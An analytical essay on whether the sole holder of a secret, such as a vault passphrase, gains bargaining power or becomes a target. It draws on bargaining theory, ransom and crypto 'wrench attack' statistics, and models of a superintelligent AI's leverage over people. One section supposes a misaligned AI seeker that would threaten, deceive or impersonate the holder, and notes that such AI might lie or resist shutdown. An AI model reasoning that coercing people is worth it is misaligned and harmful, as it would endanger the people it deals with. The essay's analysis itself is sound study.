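# Whether holding a unique secret protects a person or makes them a target

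## What a unique secret is and why someone would want it

A unique secret is information that only one living person knows and that no one else can find in any record. Suppose Mara alone knows the passphrase to a digital vault, an encrypted store that holds her organisation's files and digital money. She memorised the passphrase and never wrote it down. The one colleague who also knew it has died, and the company that hosts the vault cannot open it without her, so the contents will stay locked for good if she dies. Anyone who enters the passphrase can open the vault and set a new passphrase.

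Mara holds a secret that nobody else knows. A seeker is any party, human or AI, that wants the secret learned, used or suppressed. Being the only source looks like bargaining power, but it also makes Mara the one person worth threatening, deceiving or imitating. Whether the bargaining power or the danger matters more depends partly on the kind of secret and partly on what the seeker wants done with it.

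### Four kinds of secret

Three properties of a secret affect what happens when someone bargains for it or tries to take it. If the seeker can check an answer at once, a lie gives the holder very little extra time. If the holder can hand the secret over in parts, she can ask for something in return for each part. And if someone can change the secret after a leak, the stolen version may become worthless.

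| Kind of secret | Can the seeker check it at once? | Can the holder hand it over in parts? | Can anyone change it after a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential, such as a passphrase | Yes, by trying it | Hardly; half a passphrase opens nothing | Yes, while its owner still controls the lock |
| Fact, such as a hiding place or a name | Only by going to look or asking around | Yes, from the country down to the house | Sometimes; an owner can move an object, but a name stays out |
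| Skill or know-how | No, only by results over time | Yes, lesson by lesson | No |
| Private memory that proves identity | Only with someone who knows the answer | Rarely | No, though people can agree on another memory |

A credential is valuable only for the access it gives. Mara can be the only one who knows her passphrase because the system can check it without storing it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, describes the usual method in its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*. The system adds a random string, called a salt, to the passphrase and runs the two through a hash, a calculation that is easy to do and impractical to reverse. It stores only the result and the salt. When Mara logs in, the system repeats the calculation and compares the results. A thief who copies the stored value still has to guess passphrases one at a time,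 and NIST wants each guess to take a substantial amount of computing.

NIST also requires systems to request and check the whole password, so Mara cannot prove at the login screen that half of her passphrase is genuine. That half would still help a thief who has copied the stored value, because each word she reveals leaves fewer combinations to try. NIST requires systems to force a password change when there is evidence of compromise, so if Mara's passphrase leaks, whoever opens her vault first, she or the thief, can shut the other out.

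The only person who knows where a stolen painting is can reveal its location in stages, naming the country, then the town, then the building. Someone looking for the painting may confirm some of these details along the way, but they have to travel to the building to make the final check, so a false address wastes the time spent on the journey.

Know-how is harder to put into words. A technician who keeps an old furnace running by its sound and smell may be unable to explain how, even to a willing pupil. The pupil has to watch, practise and fail for months, and it is hard to tell whether the failures come from a slow pupil, a poor teacher or a teacher who is holding something back. This kind of secret therefore spreads slowly, and someone who wants it will often find it easier to have the technician do the work than to learn the trade.

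In attempted fraud, a private memory can help show who is speaking when a familiar voice no longer can. Fortune (2024) reported that a Ferrari executive took a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive noticed a slightly mechanical intonation and asked for the title of the book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the call ended abruptly.

That book title was not strictly a unique secret, because two people knew it. At least two usually must, since a memory proves identity only to someone who can tell a right answer from a wrong one. NIST removed security questions from its list of accepted methods, and *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers* gives the reasons. The answers are often "private but not secret", and people use the same ones on several sites and remember them loosely. Hashing the answers doesn't work very well, because "Central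 High" and "Central High School" are the same answer to a person but produce unrelated hashes, so a service often has to store the answer in readable form. A memory used this way therefore tends to leave a second copy in a database or in another person's head, and a seeker who wants to pass as Mara can look for that copy without approaching her.

### What the seeker wants from the holder

Seekers do not all want the same thing from a holder, and the difference decides whether they have any use for her alive.

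The simplest interest someone can have in a secret is to learn it. A thief who wants to empty the vault needs Mara alive and able to talk, because the passphrase would be lost if she died. The thief has this reason to keep her alive only until she has given the passphrase and the thief has checked it, which might take a minute. With the technician who runs the furnace, the reason would last for months because that secret takes longer to learn.

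Other seekers don't need to learn the secret, because they can make the holder use it for them. The UK's National Crime Agency, in *Kidnap and extortion*, describes the "tiger kidnap", in which criminals seize a hostage, or claim to have done so, to force someone with immediate and unrestricted access to what they want to help them steal it from an institution. The hostage may be a relative, so the employee's usefulness protects the employee but puts someone else in danger. In the agency's example of an "express kidnap", kidnappers march a student to a cash machine at knifepoint, several times if necessary, and hold the student until they have enough money. Because the student's card and PIN remain useful after each withdrawal, the kidnappers have a reason to keep the student alive but also a reason not to let the student go.

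People who cannot do what a criminal demands are less attractive victims. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives the example of a time lock on a bank vault. The manager cannot open the vault before morning, even under threat, so a robber who knows this has less reason to make the threat. Mara, however, can reveal her secret at any time, and a seeker who has studied her will know it.

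The remaining interest is to keep the holder from telling anyone. Suppose that the vault contains proof of a fraud the seeker committed. This seeker does not want the passphrase and would be content if the vault stayed shut forever. Mara is a standing risk while she lives, and because nobody else can open the vault, her death would remove that risk entirely. If ten people knew the passphrase, killing one of them would achieve almost nothing. The thief needs Mara alive because only she knows the passphrase, but for the same reason, killing her would be enough to protect the fraudster. Bribing her, locking her up or ruining her reputation might also work, and a fraudster who worries about a murder investigation may prefer one of these, but would still not need her alive.

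A seeker's interest can change. A thief who has just learned the passphrase wants Mara quiet, at least until the vault is empty, because a warning would let her organisation open it first and change the lock. Schelling describes a kidnapper in a similar position, who would like to release his prisoner but cannot be sure that the prisoner will not inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but they may find no way to make the promise binding. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could confess to something shameful, or commit a compromising act in front of the captor, so that the captor has something to use against him after the release.

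### Some terms from bargaining theory

Economists have a vocabulary for situations like these, and four of its terms come up repeatedly in arguments about secrets.

Leverage is the ability to withhold something the other side needs or to make it worse off. The only plumber who answers the phone on a holiday weekend has leverage over a household with a burst pipe, and loses most of it when a second plumber answers. Mohseni (2026) makes a similar point about AI with a game-theoretic model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. In the model, humans have leverage over an AI if it depends on what they supply or if they can make it worse off when bargaining fails. But when the AI can buy the same input from any of several identical groups of people, the groups undercut one another, and each ends up with no more than it would have had without a deal. The AI's dependence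 therefore benefits a supplier only if nobody can undercut that supplier. Mara meets that condition by definition, as long as the seeker needs the vault opened and has no other way to achieve the same goal.

The disagreement point is what each side ends up with if the two reach no bargain, including any harm one then does to the other. For two neighbours quarrelling over a fence, it might be a lawsuit, with a lawyer's bill for each. The no-interaction baseline is what each side would have had if the two had never met, which for the neighbours means no quarrel and no bill. Settling out of court can leave both neighbours better off than a lawsuit would, but still poorer than if they had never met.

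Mohseni puts the relation between these two benchmarks in a short formula. If *b* is the weaker side's baseline and *δ* is the fraction of it that this side loses when bargaining fails, then its disagreement point is

*d* = (1 − *δ*) × *b*.

When the seeker can't harm Mara, *δ* is zero and the two benchmarks are equal. When it can, *d* falls below *b*, and she may sensibly accept an offer that leaves her worse off than if the seeker had never heard of her. The passphrase may improve Mara's position against a seeker who has already approached her, but it may also be the only reason the seeker came, which is easy to overlook when asking whether a secret "protects" its holder.

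A commitment problem arises when a promise or threat fails because everyone can see that its maker will later gain by breaking it. Schelling's everyday example is a company's "right" to be sued. A company that no court could force to repay its debts would find it hard to borrow, because lenders would expect it to default. Schelling's kidnapper and prisoner have no court to enforce a promise between them, so even a promise they both want isn't believable. A threat can fail in the same way if carrying it out would leave the seeker worse off, because the holder may doubt that the seeker will follow through.

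### When the seeker is an AI

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such a system might give false information, conceal undesirable actions or resist shutdown to keep pursuing its goals. Experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI systems.

There are three positions on how Mara's secret would affect her if a system of this kind needed it to get something it wanted. One is that the secret protects her, because an AI that needs what only she knows has to keep her alive and has a reason to offer her something for her help. Another is that it makes her a target, because the AI also has a reason to seek her out, and threatening, deceiving or impersonating her may be easier than rewarding her. The third is that a capable AI would find a way to do without her.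 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue something similar about people in general in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Little has been written about a lone secret holder who faces an AI, and even the broader idea of making deals with AI systems has had little formal treatment. *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, published in Transformer, says most of the discussion has taken place at conference dinners and in comment threads on the forum LessWrong. One forum post, *AI Needs Us?*, comes close to the subject. It argues that an AI bent on knowing as much as possible would preserve humanity, because human society is too complex to simulate perfectly and people are the only complete source of information about people. A commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, the AI would also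 have to build ever larger computers to find more digits of pi, and could use the atoms in human bodies to do it. Mara's secret lacks the kind of value the post describes, because a passphrase is only a few words long and the original adds nothing once someone has copied it.

The arguments for all three positions are therefore borrowed from work on humanity's leverage over AI, the economics of bargaining and interrogation, and the record of crimes against people with access. These crimes are kidnappings, attacks on people who hold the keys to digital money, and insider recruitment, which means persuading, paying or pressuring someone with legitimate access to misuse it. The borrowed arguments fit Mara's case imperfectly. Mohseni treats the whole human population as one party in most of the model, and a population can withhold its labour or fight back on a scale that one employee cannot. The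 criminal cases involve lone victims, but the people who threatened them could go to prison, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for an AI.

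## The case that a secret protects its holder

The thief who wants to open the vault needs Mara alive, able to remember the passphrase and willing to reveal it. Someone who is concussed, drugged or badly short of sleep may mix up the words, so hurting her could prevent the thief from opening the vault. An unwilling holder can give false answers or claim to have forgotten. The simplest way to meet all three conditions may be to treat her well and pay her.

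This applies even more to the furnace technician, who would have to stay healthy, attentive and reasonably content through months of lessons. A seeker might even protect a holder from other people. If the fraudster with something to hide in the vault planned to kill Mara, a thief who still needed the passphrase would have a reason to warn her.

### What the passphrase would fetch

Bargaining theory can quantify this. The mathematician John Nash proposed that two sides will settle on the deal that maximizes the product of their gains, with each side's gain measured from its disagreement point (what it would get without a deal). When they are dividing money and bargain equally well, each side therefore gets half the surplus, which is the total they gain by agreeing.

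Suppose the contents of the vault are worth 100 to the seeker, and the next best way in, perhaps paying specialists to guess the passphrase, costs 60. Suppose also that the seeker cannot use force and that helping would cost Mara nothing. Without a deal, the seeker spends 60 and ends up with 40, while Mara gets 0. A deal saves the seeker that 60, which is the surplus. If Mara's price is *p*, she gains *p* and the seeker gains 60 − *p*. The product of their gains, (60 − *p*) × *p*, is largest when *p* is 30, so Mara gets 30 and the seeker keeps 70.

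If the vault were worth 1,000, Mara would still get 30, because the seeker could make 940 without her and her help would still save it only 60. No seeker will pay more for her help than the alternative costs, however valuable the vault is. Her price could rise above 30 if helping cost her something. If she would lose a job worth 20 to her, the surplus would shrink to 40, and she would get 20 to cover the loss plus half of the 40. If helping would cost her more than 60, they would not make a deal.

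Economists disagree about whether the seeker's alternative belongs in the disagreement point. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argue that an alternative should affect the deal only if the bargainer would otherwise leave and take it, and their experiment favoured this prediction over the conventional one. On this view, Mara and the seeker split the 100 equally, because the seeker's 50 is more than the 40 it could get alone. When the vault is worth 1,000, an equal split would give the seeker only 500, and it would leave unless it got at least 940, so Mara gets 60.

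| Value of the vault | Cost of the next best way in | Mara's price if the alternative sets the disagreement point | Mara's price if the alternative matters only when the seeker would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 30 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | No other way in | 50 | 50 |

The two methods give different prices, but neither lets Mara charge more than the alternative costs. Even the second method may overstate her share. According to *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, which studies a seller who can trade with either of two buyers, the seller may get anything from half of the better buyer's valuation to all of it. If the seeker's alternative is another person to bargain with, the seeker is in the seller's position, and Mara's share could be anything from nothing to 50.

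Mara's safety depends on how much the seeker would lose if she died before talking, not on how high a price she can charge. In the original example, the seeker gets 70 with her help and 40 without it, so it would make sense to spend up to 30 on keeping her safe. If she could charge the full 60, the seeker would end up with 40 either way and would have no financial reason to keep her alive. Mara is therefore safer if she leaves the seeker a good part of the gain.

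### Why a superintelligence might trade

An AI that cared nothing for people might still be better off buying from them than stealing. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, makes this argument about humanity as a whole. The AI in the model is far more capable than any person and wants to make paperclips. It needs zinc to make them, and people own the zinc. Thompson starts with people in a fairly strong position and then weakens that position step by step.

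At the start, governments can still punish theft by, for example, cutting the AI's supply of electricity or computing power. The AI would steal if it could escape punishment, but it prefers trading to being punished, so it trades as long as it expects governments to act. They will act only if punishing the theft leaves them better off than tolerating it.

Thompson then makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals. If it takes all the zinc, people will move part of their production to a rival's territory. The AI may do better by "skimming", which means taking little enough each year that people stay. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything, *T* its yearly income from skimming, and *s* what it can still take each year after people have left. Let *w* be the weight it gives to next year's income compared with this year's. The AI skims if

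*w* × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If taking everything yields 10 in the first year and 2 a year after that from what is left, while skimming yields 6 every year, the AI will skim as long as it values next year's income at least half as much as this year's.

The same inequality applies when the AI has no rivals and people have nowhere to go, because people who lose everything have little reason to produce more. A patient AI will tax them but leave them enough to keep working. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He accepts that such an AI might enslave people, but argues that it would still provide food, health care and education if these raised their output.

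In the last version, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. People respond by producing just enough zinc for themselves, which leaves hardly anything to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay before people produce it. It will pay if the gain from trade, discounted for the wait, is at least what it could get by ignoring people. People then deliver what they promised, because the AI would otherwise take what little they have.

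Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI cares little about the future.

The argument applies well to the furnace technician. Next month's work does not exist yet, so nobody can steal it, and the technician can refuse to do it without payment in advance. A seeker who mistreats the technician today risks losing months of future work. If a rival owns another furnace, the technician may be able to leave and take the skill along.

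This argument applies poorly to Mara, whose passphrase already exists. She can threaten to sell it to a rival only until the first seeker has it. After opening the vault, the seeker has no further income from her to protect. Punishment might still deter a thief, but it would undo less of the harm than in Thompson's model, where governments take back the stolen zinc. Nobody can remove a passphrase from a thief's memory, and changing the lock helps only if her organisation does it before the thief opens the vault.

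Some secrets fall between these two. If an informant hears something new every week, a seeker could extract what the informant already knows, but only what the informant has yet to hear gives the seeker a reason to keep the informant in place. Mara's passphrase would also resemble Thompson's future zinc if no amount of force could get it out of her. So for a password, most of the argument depends on whether force works.

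### How much the AI has to depend on people

Thompson argues that a superintelligence might want zinc from people because of comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better at making zinc, it might have more valuable uses for its computing power. Mohseni accepts that people may contribute something in this way but argues that it may not be enough to keep them as well off as they were before AI.

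In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. Three quantities decide whether trade can benefit both sides when the AI does not care about people:

- *θ* (theta) is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human support. At 0 it can produce nothing alone, and at 1 it does not need people at all.
- *x̄* is the smallest share of the resources that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure in good enough shape to support the AI fully.
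- *x*ₕ is the share that would leave people exactly as well off as they were before AI.

A deal that leaves both sides above their no-interaction baselines exists only if

*θ* < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ),

where "max" means the larger of the two shares. If the AI gives people a share *x* that is large enough to sustain their support, it keeps 1 − *x* and uses it at full productivity. Without people, it keeps everything but works at the lower productivity *θ*. It therefore gains from the deal only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*. People gain only if *x* is more than *x*ₕ. The condition says that there must be room between these limits for a share that also reaches *x̄*.

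In one of Mohseni's illustrations, AI makes resources three times as productive when people use them, so people need only a third of them to live as well as before. Keeping human labour and institutions going takes 5%. Trade can then benefit both sides as long as *θ* is below two thirds. The AI's total productive capacity doesn't affect this limit, because greater capability raises its output with and without people in the same proportion.

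Even when such a deal exists, the two sides may not reach it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power will offer people only enough to keep them working or to match what they would have without a deal, whichever is more. Mohseni traces a path on which the AI's independence, bargaining power, capability and capacity for harm all grow together. On that path, people fall below their old standard of living when *θ* is about 0.34, well before it reaches two thirds.

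Mohseni sounds much gloomier than Thompson, partly because Thompson asks whether the AI would leave people anything, while Mohseni asks whether they would be better off than before they met it. An AI that taxed people heavily for centuries would support Thompson's argument and still leave them worse off than before they met it. Similarly, Mara could survive an encounter with the seeker without being glad that it happened.

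The model also puts numbers on the two sources of leverage. The AI's dependence on people is 1 − *θ*, and the cost they can impose on it if bargaining fails is *γ* (gamma), a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources at full productivity. An AI that does not care about people will leave them above their baseline only if the two together exceed the share they need:

*x*ₕ < 1 − *θ* + *γ*.

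Suppose people need a third of the resources, the AI is 90% independent, and people could destroy a tenth of its output. The right-hand side is then 0.2, which is less than the third they need.

Mohseni expects both sources to shrink as AI becomes more capable. Dependence would end if AI could do all the work that people do and robots could run the whole supply chain for computing. The damage people can do would matter less as AI output grows, even if their power to cause it stayed the same. Destroying 10 units of output removes a tenth of what an AI makes if it produces 100, but only a thousandth if it produces 10,000. Mohseni assumes both trends rather than deriving them, and allows that dependence might last if new tasks for people keep appearing.

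Mara is easier to satisfy than humanity because she had no income from the vault before the seeker came. Any payment leaves her better off, provided that she loses nothing by helping and the seeker cannot harm her. Her seeker can get 40 of the vault's 100 without her, so its independence is 0.4. A deal remains possible until the seeker can do entirely without her, but her share shrinks as its independence rises. At an independence of 0.99, the surplus is 1 and her half is 0.5. She has very little of the other kind of leverage, because one employee cannot switch off a power grid.

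Another of Mohseni's calculations seems to favour people in Mara's position. In it, a group that makes up 5% of the population controls something the AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain. The group stays above its baseline until the AI's independence reaches about 0.92, even if the AI gives its welfare no weight. Everyone else needs the AI to care about them a great deal at much lower levels of independence. But Mohseni also assumes that the group has more bargaining power than everyone else and loses much less if bargaining fails. If everyone else has the same two advantages, they no longer need the AI to care about them when its independence is 0.5. Mara also controls something scarce, but she may have neither of these two advantages.

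### What hostages show about being worth something alive

The nearest real-life evidence comes from kidnapping for ransom, where a captive's survival often depends on what somebody will pay. Anja Shortland, an economist at King's College London who studies the trade, says in *The economics of kidnapping* (Ryssdal, Hollenhorst and Palacios, 2019) that 97.5% of hostages with ransom insurance come back alive. Captors have an incentive to keep hostages alive because, as Shortland explains in King's College London's *From Somali Pirates to Ransomware* (2026), people negotiate only if the hostage is still alive. According to Hostage International's *Risks to the hostage*, the risk of death is low when kidnappers regard the hostage as part of a transaction, and the most dangerous time is during or just after the abduction.

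People with insurance also get experienced negotiators, so their survival rate reflects more than their value to the kidnappers. Comparing hostages whose governments follow different policies is more revealing. According to New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), which covers Western hostages taken between 2001 and 2016, 81% of those held by jihadist groups who came from European Union countries other than the United Kingdom regained their freedom, compared with 25% of Americans and 33% of Britons, whose governments refuse to make concessions. The contrast also appears within a single group, ISIS, which released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria, while all four Americans died.

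This fits the idea that a captive is safer when someone is prepared to pay, but there are other explanations. New America notes that the prominence of the United States probably makes its citizens targets. Shortland adds that terrorists often kill hostages from countries that refuse to negotiate to pressure governments that are still negotiating. Some of those Americans and Britons may therefore have been killed to raise the price of other captives. A sole holder is safer in this respect, since a seeker who kills the only person with the passphrase has nobody left to buy it from.

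Mara's secret protects her only while the thief expects to get it, so she may lose that protection by vowing never to talk. If the thief is certain that she will never give up the passphrase, she is worth little, like a hostage whose government will never pay a kidnapper who wants money. Former hostage Nigel Brennan told SBS, the Australian broadcaster, that his father offered $20,000 within the first two weeks because the kidnappers would have no reason to keep the hostages alive if they had no value. Brennan believes that the offer improved his early treatment. He says that another hostage, Amanda, whose family told the kidnappers for 12 months that they had no money, fared much worse.

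If the ransom is something the captive knows, however, the captive is also the one who has to hand it over. In an ordinary kidnapping, someone outside can demand proof that the hostage is alive and refuse to reward violence. Shortland (2019) explains in *Held to ransom* that if a family offers more money after each threat, the kidnappers will repeat the threats and make them worse. The hostage is safer if the family changes the subject, but relatives usually need a calm adviser to do this while someone they love is begging for their life. Mara would have to do it herself while the seeker was hurting her.

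She would also lack the outside help that pushes kidnappers to keep their promises. Syndicates at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, sell ransom insurance and collect information on which groups keep their word. Kidnappers who want to collect more ransoms have a reason to return hostages alive, because future victims' families may not pay otherwise. A seeker who wants one passphrase from one person may not expect any future deals, and nobody else may ever find out whether it kept its word.

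Cryptocurrency, digital money that anyone with the right password can move, has produced cases closer to Mara's. The *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report*, from the security company CertiK, describes how attackers in Vienna tortured a 21-year-old man for the passwords to two digital wallets, emptied the wallets and then killed him. Babel, a Ukrainian news outlet, reports that one of the suspects was an acquaintance and that they had lured him to the meeting under a pretext. The CertiK report also describes a couple in the United Arab Emirates whose kidnappers killed them when their wallets turned out to hold less than expected. In both cases, the victims died when their attackers had no more money to gain from them. This is consistent with the idea that being valuable protects a captive, but only while the attackers still have something to gain.

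In a New York case from May 2025, prosecutors say two men held an Italian man in a Manhattan town house for 17 days and tortured him to get his Bitcoin password. By their account, reported by CBS News, he escaped after telling one of the men that he would give him the password but that it was on his laptop. If that is right, he stayed alive while he withheld the password, but he was still tortured. Both men pleaded not guilty, and Fortune (2025) reports that their lawyers dispute that he was a captive, citing photos and videos of him smiling and moving freely around Manhattan.

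## The case that a secret makes its holder a target

If the man in Vienna had not known the passwords to two digital wallets, his attackers would probably have left him alone. The argument that a secret protects its holder omits this risk because it covers only what happens after someone has come for the secret.

### The cheapest way in

Someone who wants to open the vault will compare the ways in and take the easiest. A better lock is harder to break, but Mara, who holds the secret, is as easy to attack as before. If the lock keeps improving, attacking her eventually becomes the easiest way in.

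Cryptocurrency owners use the term "wrench attack" for a physical attack or threat that forces someone to hand over digital assets or the keys to them. According to the *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report*, the name comes from an xkcd cartoon, which joked that a $5 wrench would defeat strong encryption more effectively than a supercomputer. *The Rise of Crypto Wrench Attacks*, by the British trade association CryptoUK, argues that cyberattacks take skill, time and specialist knowledge, whereas intimidation requires few resources and works at once. Charles Marino, who runs the security firm Sentinel, thinks better defences are already pushing criminals towards violence, according to a Bloomberg article quoted in *Wrench Attacks* (DSHR's Blog, 2026).

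Digital money attracts this kind of attack because one person can often move all of it. The security researcher Olejnik explains in *Physical attacks on crypto holders* that a transfer takes only minutes and that no bank can delay or reverse it. Mara's vault has the same weakness unless she splits control of it with other people.

Thieves can also exploit a secret's holder without violence. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (Yavas and Brömme, 2026) examines three of the largest thefts of digital money. In the biggest, the 2025 theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, the cryptography worked as intended, but the thieves had tampered with the software that the exchange's authorised signers used, and the signers approved the transfer themselves.

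Violent attacks still account for a small share of stolen cryptocurrency. ITWeb's *Crypto holders becoming targets for kidnappers* cites estimates from the analysis firm Chainalysis that in 2025 hackers stole $3.4 billion and scammers took $17 billion, compared with $58 million for violent attackers. Dagens PS's *Våldsvåg mot ägare av krypto* reports that in August 2026 thieves emptied about 5,000 Bitcoin wallets in an attack on Coldcard, a device for storing keys offline. They took more than three times as much as violent attackers had taken worldwide in the first half of the year. Forcing a person to give up her key is therefore the easiest approach only when the key is well protected and tricking her would be harder.

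### What force does to Mara's price

In the earlier example, the vault was worth 100 to the seeker, guessing the passphrase would cost it 60, and Mara could sell her help for 30. That seeker could not use force. Suppose now that it can, and that force succeeds 70% of the time, costs the seeker 10 and harms Mara by 50. The seeker's expected payoff from force is

0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60.

Force is worth 60 to the seeker, more than the 40 it could get by guessing, so the seeker will use force if it and Mara fail to agree. Force would leave Mara with −50, so their combined payoff without a deal is 10. Opening the vault peacefully is worth 100, so a deal creates a surplus of 90. An equal split adds 45 to each side's payoff, leaving the seeker with 105 and Mara with −5. Mara receives nothing for opening the vault and pays the seeker 5 to leave her unharmed.

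Mara would be sensible to take this deal, because −5 is much better than −50. But if she had never known the passphrase, she would have had 0.

The example is very simple, and more realistic assumptions can move the answer in either direction. For instance, a seeker whose violence fails could still pay specialists to guess, which raises its payoff from force to 72 and leaves Mara with −11. The 70% is also an assumption, since people in pain may give wrong answers or none at all.

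The risk of punishment helps Mara. If the seeker expects to lose another 10 to fines or prison time by using violence, she breaks even. As that expected loss rises towards 20, her payoff rises towards 5. Just above 20, guessing becomes better for the seeker than force, so she no longer has to believe the threat of force and her price jumps to 30. The fear of being shut down might have the same effect on an AI, but only if it expected people to trace the violence back to it.

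Economists' disagreement about outside alternatives matters even more here than before. In Binmore and colleagues' view, the seeker would have to get at least 60, and Mara would keep the other 40. This plausibly describes a seeker who emails her an offer and would have to break off the talks to attack her, but it poorly describes men who are already in her kitchen and can hurt her while they bargain.

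A seeker may also attack Mara without bargaining first, causing her the full harm of 50. If a seeker who finds her is equally likely to attack her at once or pay her 30, knowing the passphrase is worth −10 to her on average.

Being the only holder matters because the seeker then knows whom to attack. Let *q* be the chance that a particular person knows the passphrase. Attacking that person is worth 70*q* − 10 to the seeker, which is better than guessing only if *q* is above about 71%. Suppose that one of ten employees knows the passphrase and the seeker has no idea which. Attacking any one of them is worth −3, so the seeker leaves them all alone. If the seeker learns that Mara is the only holder, *q* becomes 1 for her and attacking her is worth 60 again. If the seeker has no way to guess the passphrase, attacking someone is worthwhile once *q* is above about 14%.

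### The record of wrench attacks

People who keep the keys to their own digital money are the largest group in roughly Mara's position. *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, 2024), the fullest academic study of attacks on them, covers 105 attacks found in news articles from December 2014 to October 2023. The attackers got the money or the means of access in 70 of the 99 attacks with a reported outcome, or 71%, which is close to the 70% in Mara's example. Six of the 105 attacks were mainly murders.

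CertiK (2026) counted 52 attacks worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 39 in the first half of 2025. France accounted for 33 of them, compared with 10 a year earlier. The whole increase came between January and March, as there were 17 attacks from April to June in both years. CertiK also counted 20 home invasions, up from 1, while torture cases stayed at 4 and murders at 1.

Chainalysis counted 46 attempted violent cryptocurrency robberies up to late June 2026. Twelve (26%) ended in a payment, according to Revista EyN's *Robos violentos de criptomonedas se estiman en US$30 millones a junio*. The share was 49% (47 of 95) in 2025 and 67% (32 of 48) in 2024. Chainalysis attributes the fall to a wave of attacks in France, where attackers choose their victims less carefully.

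At a success rate of 26%, force would be worth only 16 to Mara's seeker, which would do better to pay for guessing. Someone attacking a digital wallet's owner usually has no such alternative, so a one-in-four chance may still be worth taking. A low payment rate also doesn't keep victims safe, because an attacker who leaves with nothing may still have hurt them. Dagens PS reported one of the worse cases, in which a gang lured two young French crypto millionaires to a flat in east London in July 2025 and held them for 52 hours. The gang burned them with cigarettes, scalded them with boiling water and got about $30,000.

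Counts of attacks in France vary widely by source. Chainalysis knew of 30 by mid-2026. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, put the number at 77 for the first half of the year, a figure CertiK quotes beside its own count of 33. Lider's *Kripto napadi u Francuskoj* reports that the interior ministry had counted 90 cases by mid-August.

The counts differ partly because CertiK includes only public attacks that it can verify, while the ministry has police records and includes threats and extortion. For 2025, CertiK counted 72 attacks worldwide and Chainalysis counted 95 attempts, but CertiK's count was higher for the first half of 2026, so neither company is simply stricter than the other.

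The growth of attacks in France is also hard to measure. CertiK reports that the minister compared his 77 cases with 45 in the first half of 2025. However, the ministry told Lider that it has no statistics for 2025 because it only began recording these crimes as a separate category on 1 January 2026. Clubic's *Crypto : un homme interpellé pour un home jacking à 900 000 euros* gives a range of 45 to 67 for all of 2025.

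The companies also label attacks differently. Chainalysis classes 52% of its 2026 cases as kidnappings and 37% as home invasions. The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026) explains that about six of those kidnappings would count as home invasions under the rule other trackers use, which would make home invasion the most common type. The dollar totals differ for a similar reason. The $30 million in that headline is what attackers took, whereas CertiK's $124 million total includes unpaid ransoms and money the authorities recovered.

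All of these counts are probably too low. Ordekian and colleagues also interviewed ten people, who described 11 attacks. The victims had reported only two of them to the police. Some feared that a report would expose them as owners of digital money and bring more attackers. Others did not expect the police to help.

The counts do not give the risk to an individual holder, because nobody knows how many people hold keys worth stealing. A rough estimate is possible for Sweden, where Dagens PS reports that 13.4% of people (about 1.4 million) own digital money and CertiK recorded two attacks in the first half of 2026. That is one attack per 700,000 owners in six months. Most of those owners probably have little to steal, and many leave their keys with an exchange. The risk must be much higher for a person criminals have identified as the sole holder of a fortune, but the published figures do not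 show by how much.

### How attackers find the holder

An attacker needs to know who has the key and where that person lives. A French tax official is accused of selling this information. According to The Block, Chainalysis says that the official's files on wealthy owners included their names, addresses, phone numbers and holdings. Crystal Intelligence, which sells tools for tracing digital money, reports that the information went to a network that charged about €800 per profile. That is very little compared with what an attack can bring in. In March 2026, attackers forced a couple near Paris to hand over about €900,000 in Bitcoin.

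Companies leak similar information. Criminals bribed customer support workers in India for access to the records of the American exchange Coinbase, and for months could see customers' names, addresses and account balances, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by DSHR's Blog. In January 2026, the French tax-reporting firm Waltio disclosed a breach that affected about 50,000 users. One interviewee told Ordekian and colleagues that the rules requiring exchanges to identify their customers create "a shopping list for criminals".

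Chainalysis considers the tax leak the most likely cause of the French wave, but Gizmodo's *French tax agent allegedly sold personal data of crypto users to criminals* notes that no report connects the official's sales to a particular theft. France also has a large and visible crypto industry, and many victims had made themselves easy to find. Of the 105 attacks that Ordekian and colleagues studied, 27 were on professionals or public figures in the field, and about a quarter took place when people met in person to trade.

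In Mara's example, a leak of this kind raises *q*. The leaked files showed who was likely to know a password, and the attackers could get the password itself from the victim, so the files didn't have to contain it. Mara may therefore guard the passphrase perfectly and still be in danger if people find out that she is the only one who knows it.

Anyone who wants to use a secret as leverage has to reveal that they hold it. Mara cannot ask for 30, or for protection, until the seeker knows that she alone has the passphrase. But once the seeker knows that, the seeker also knows that attacking her is worthwhile. Eight of the ten people whom Ordekian and colleagues interviewed recommended keeping a low profile, which is sound advice for avoiding attacks but means giving up the bargaining power.

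People can also be targeted by mistake. Ordekian and colleagues found that attackers often assume that anyone who works with digital money owns a lot of it, so having little is not much protection. If a seeker wrongly believes that Mara knows the passphrase, she faces the same violence but has no passphrase to hand over.

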